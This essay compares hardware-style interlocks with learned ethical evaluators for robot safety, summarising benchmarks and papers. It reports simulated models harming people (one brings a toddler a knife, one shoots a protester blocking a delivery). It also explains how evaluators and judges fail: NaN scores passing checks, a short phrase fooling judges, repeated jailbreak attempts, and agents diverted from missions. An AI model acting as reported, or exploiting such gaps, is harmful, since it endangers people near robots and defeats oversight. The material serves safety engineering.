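In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the enforcer selected the right response every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, including less than 2 milliseconds to evaluate the rules. But the test program supplied conditions such as "the patient has a physical problem" directly, so the tests show that the enforcer follows its rules but not whether a robot can recognize a patient in pain.

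*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a reasoner that compares two actions on the most important principle where they differ. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the reasoner ranks lying to an attacker about someone's whereabouts above telling the truth. If two actions tie on every principle, it reports that it can't decide, so a person can step in. Its inputs are true-or-false statements such as "this action endangers life", and Drechsler and Plump point out that a formally correct decision can still be inappropriate if those statements misdescribe the scene. Written rules make the decision easy to inspect, but a robot with cameras usually needs a trained model to produce the statements.

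### A learned governor and its errors

A learned evaluator gets its standard of what is acceptable from examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built one for a robot arm. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on a dataset called ETHICS, which contains short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behavior. The model reads a description of the robot's task and gives the probability that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates

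risk = 0.6 × probability of unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

where uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two class probabilities, and variance measures how far apart they are. If the risk is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

The last two terms contribute little. As the model goes from certain to undecided, uncertainty rises from zero to its maximum while variance falls from its maximum to zero. With the usual sample formula for variance, the two terms together add between 0.075 and 0.1, so the score is roughly 0.6 times the probability plus a constant. The score can never exceed 0.7, so a threshold of 0.75 would approve everything. The paper gives no value for the threshold.

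The model was right on 73 percent of 2,782 descriptions outside the training set. Labeling everything acceptable would have been right on 54 percent. The model missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, or 33 percent, and flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, or 22 percent.

The model's loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the other examples. Always answering "50 percent" would give a loss of 0.69, so by the end of training the model's probabilities on the other examples were worse than that constant answer, even though most of its verdicts were right. This matters because the risk score uses the probabilities.

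Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting but consider the pattern consistent with a conservative safety filter. A conservative filter would raise many false alarms but miss very little, and this one missed a third of the cases it should have caught. It also has no camera input, so "Hand the pan to the child" gets the same score whether the pan is hot or cold. They tested it on simulated task descriptions and plan to add vision and trials on real robots.

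### Semantic safety in current robot models

Much larger models do better. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure semantic safety, or avoiding harm that depends on what objects and actions mean. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025) introduced the first of them. On questions based on injuries reported by hospitals, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the desired answer about 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92 percent on these questions when given Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as its written rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6 percent across the whole benchmark.

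Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which tests common sense, such as keeping a hot drink away from a child. It adds videos of developing accidents and questions about the limits of a particular robot. For example, Jindal and colleagues tell a model that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and check whether its choices stay within that limit. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, models did better on ASIMOV-2.0 with text than with video, none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's constraints, and small models that fit on a robot did worse than large ones in the cloud.

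In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's skills and asks a person for help when uncertain. A fourth benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of attempts to trick it.

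A model that shows good judgment about a written situation can still act harmfully when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five recent Claude models six everyday situations, first as text and then through the camera and controls of a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always harmless. In the simulation, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so the results are not real-world failure rates.

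Models also differ widely. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package using an armed simulated robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

The RoboHarm benchmark gave three models five deliberately hazardous tasks to carry out on real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time and almost never refused the others.

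In all three experiments, the model controlled the robot rather than checking another controller's plan. A separate evaluator with a clear view and only one question to answer might well do better, but it would have to interpret the same kind of camera images that the Claude models misinterpreted.

### The two compared

| | Interlock | Learned ethical evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The numbers in each command, their timing and sometimes a few sensor readings | The proposed action, the scene and the instruction, as text or images |
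| Type of guarantee | A proof that covers every command, under stated assumptions | An error rate on test cases, or a statistical bound for similar cases |
| Speed | Microseconds, so it can check every command | Milliseconds for a small classifier, seconds for some large models |
| Unfamiliar input | Applies the same limits | Returns a score anyway, which may be confident and wrong |
| Exposure to manipulation | Someone has to alter its code, limits or sensors | Words or images in the scene may be enough |
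| Auditability | One person can read it and test every boundary | Tests can only sample its behavior |
| Cost of a false alarm | Usually a trimmed or repeated command, sometimes a full stop | A refused task, or a stop halfway through one |

Ethical evaluators are usually too slow to check each command as an interlock does. The example actuator receives seven new commands in the 76 milliseconds that the SLEEC enforcer takes. An evaluator therefore usually approves a whole action in advance, and the approval can go out of date. If the evaluation takes two seconds, a child running at 2 meters per second can cover 4 meters before the arm starts to move.

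Approval in advance also has a theoretical limit when a language model controls the robot by writing programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checker can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones by examining their code. A program that opens a safe once it has solved a puzzle is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution, and no method can determine that for every puzzle. Monitoring the program as it runs is enough to catch the forbidden step when it comes. A time limit makes every program checkable in advance, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program. The theorem concerns worst cases, and Pérez-Acle found in simulations that random programs seldom cause the problem. The theorem still favors checking at the moment of action, as an interlock already does.

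Persistence can help an attacker manipulate a learned ethical evaluator, as can skill. If the evaluator resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, and each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 139 tries. A speed cap on a separate microcontroller applies the same limit on every try, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker exceed it.

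False alarms become a serious problem when bad requests are rare. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them unacceptable, and uses an evaluator with the error rates of the DistilBERT governor. It blocks about 7 of the 10, along with 214 of the 990 acceptable requests. Only 3 percent of its refusals are justified, so the owner will probably switch it off. A late refusal can also create a hazard. If the evaluator's output changes to a refusal while the arm is holding a hot pan over a child, stopping the arm would leave the pan there.

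### When the score is NaN

An evaluator is also a neural network, so its score can be NaN for the same reasons a command can. The rule "block if the score is at least the threshold" then lets the action through, because any such comparison with NaN is false.

Published definitions use both forms of the test. The algorithm for the DistilBERT governor executes the task if the risk is below the threshold and otherwise moves the arm to its safe pose, so a NaN leads to the safe pose. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical theory of safety checks for AI agents, defines a judge that flags a violation if its score is at least the threshold. The theory assumes scores between 0 and 1, which rules out NaN. Code that copied the definition without checking that the score is in that range would approve every NaN.

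The same mistake can occur when the evaluator is a language model that answers in words instead of numbers. A program might search the answer for "unsafe" and allow the action if the word is missing. That program will approve an empty reply, an error message or an answer cut off after the first sentence.

An evaluator therefore needs its own interlock, which could be as short as this:

```
Allow the action only if all of these are true:
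  the verdict refers to this exact action
  the camera image behind it is less than 1 second old
  the score is finite and between 0 and 1
  the score is below the threshold
Otherwise block it.
```

The first line matters because an approval for moving a cup must not carry over to the pan the robot picks up next. The time limit in the second line depends on how quickly the scene can change. None of these lines detects an evaluator that is stuck and gives every action a score of 0.12. To catch that, the program can occasionally submit a plainly unacceptable action, without connecting the result to the motors, and trip if the evaluator approves it.

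### Exact rules where possible, a calibrated judge elsewhere

Ray's theory explains how to divide the work between fixed checks and learned judges. It concerns software agents that send email and make payments, but the division applies equally well to robots. Ray's example is an assistant with three rules:

- Never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day.
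- Send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

Ordinary code can enforce the last two rules exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and recording whether the user has withdrawn permission. A gate enforces a rule perfectly if it blocks every violation and no permitted action. Building on Schneider's work, Ray proves that the rules a gate can enforce this way are the safety properties described earlier, provided the gate can track the relevant history. The first rule doesn't qualify in practice, because deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgment.

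For a rule like that, the gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more permitted actions. Ray shows that no combination or wrapper can beat the best trade-off available from the information the judge receives, so improving on it requires better information.

The engineer can choose the threshold with conformal calibration, the method described earlier for setting caps. The engineer calibrates on known violations so that the judge misses at most a stated share of similar ones. For an agent that takes many steps, Ray's simplest version divides the allowed risk equally among the steps. If at most 5 percent of 50-step runs may contain a violation, the allowed risk is 0.1 percent per step, and the method needs at least 999 examples of violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division.

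With too few examples, the method can only meet its guarantee by blocking everything. In Ray's test of 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked all actions when the limit on misses was 5 percent. Ray used half the violations for calibration, which is 17 or 18, and a 5 percent limit requires at least 19, so this would have happened however good the judges were. The results with a 10 percent limit are more informative. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of permitted instructions.

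Ray also ran a complete agent 949 times with each of two gates and 949 times with none. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. The more lenient gate blocked 12 percent of calls and allowed 30 successful attacks, which was not significantly fewer than with no gate. In a few paired runs, an attack succeeded only when the gate was on, because a blocked agent tries something else. Recordings of an agent without a gate therefore can't fully predict how it will behave with one.

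The statistical guarantee also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. In a separate test of 11 judges, adding one short phrase to the text raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them.

Adding a sensor to a robot can sometimes let an exact rule replace a judge's decision. With an infrared thermometer in its hand, the kitchen robot could refuse to release anything above 45 degrees Celsius outside a marked area of the counter, so it would no longer need to recognize a hot pan or a child.

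### Actions that are safe but unauthorized

Some actions are wrong even though they endanger nobody. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that must carry a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. If its language model selects Station 103 instead, the robot can get there slowly, smoothly and without touching anyone. Its commands then pass every interlock, and an ethical evaluator may not flag delivering medicine to a nurse.

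AuthGuard-R checks whether an operator has authorized each action. Before the robot starts, the operator confirms a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the allowed areas, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator's digital signature makes any later change detectable. The language model can propose any action, but fixed code compares each proposal with the signed mission, and a separate gate checks physical safety. The action goes ahead only if it passes both checks. AuthGuard-R fails closed, rejecting the action or asking for clarification if a required field is missing or ambiguous.

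The code also records the source of each piece of information. Camera data may show that a corridor is blocked, but nothing the camera picks up can change the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

A learned judge might also catch the wrong destination, but less reliably. Ray tested three models on 123 pairs of identical actions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted source. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 97 percent of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56 percent, and the smallest did no better than chance. AuthGuard-R looks up the source, so it doesn't need to make this judgment.

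In 240 trials designed to divert two language models from their missions, the models proposed unauthorized actions in 109, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. Chepuri and Srivastava call this evaluation preliminary and have not yet tested the system with a full robot simulator. They assume in their proofs that the program that writes the mission and the software that tracks the robot's position are correct. AuthGuard-R will also help deliver the wrong medicine if the operator signs for it, because a signature doesn't ensure that the mission is good.

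### Whether a learned judge can be the last barrier

The argument for semantic judgment is that designers can't list in advance every object that is dangerous to every person. A robot with perfect interlocks but no understanding of its surroundings would hand over a hot pan every time, gently and within every limit. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* argues that robot safety research long dealt mainly with collisions and nearby hazards, and that this is no longer enough for robots that follow spoken requests. Researchers at Penn Engineering, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford reached a similar view in *Science Robotics*. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they found that efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robots.

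The argument against relying on a learned judge alone is based on its error rates, and the companies that build such judges accept it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes semantic reasoning on top of lower-level systems that handle tasks such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The company's models can stop a robot when a person enters the work area, but it warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory that needs a safety-rated stop still has to install a certified one.

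For collisions, force and speed, engineers can satisfy both positions by putting the evaluator first and the interlock last. If the evaluator wrongly approves a fast swing near a person, the speed cap still applies. The hot pan is a harder case because the handover command is within normal limits, so the interlock passes it. Unless someone adds a thermometer, a signed list of permitted objects or an adult who has to confirm the handover, the evaluator is the last barrier. The rule that it should never be the last barrier then limits which jobs the robot may do. Without any of those additions, the robot can carry cups in a kitchen with a child in it, but it shouldn't be able to reach the stove.
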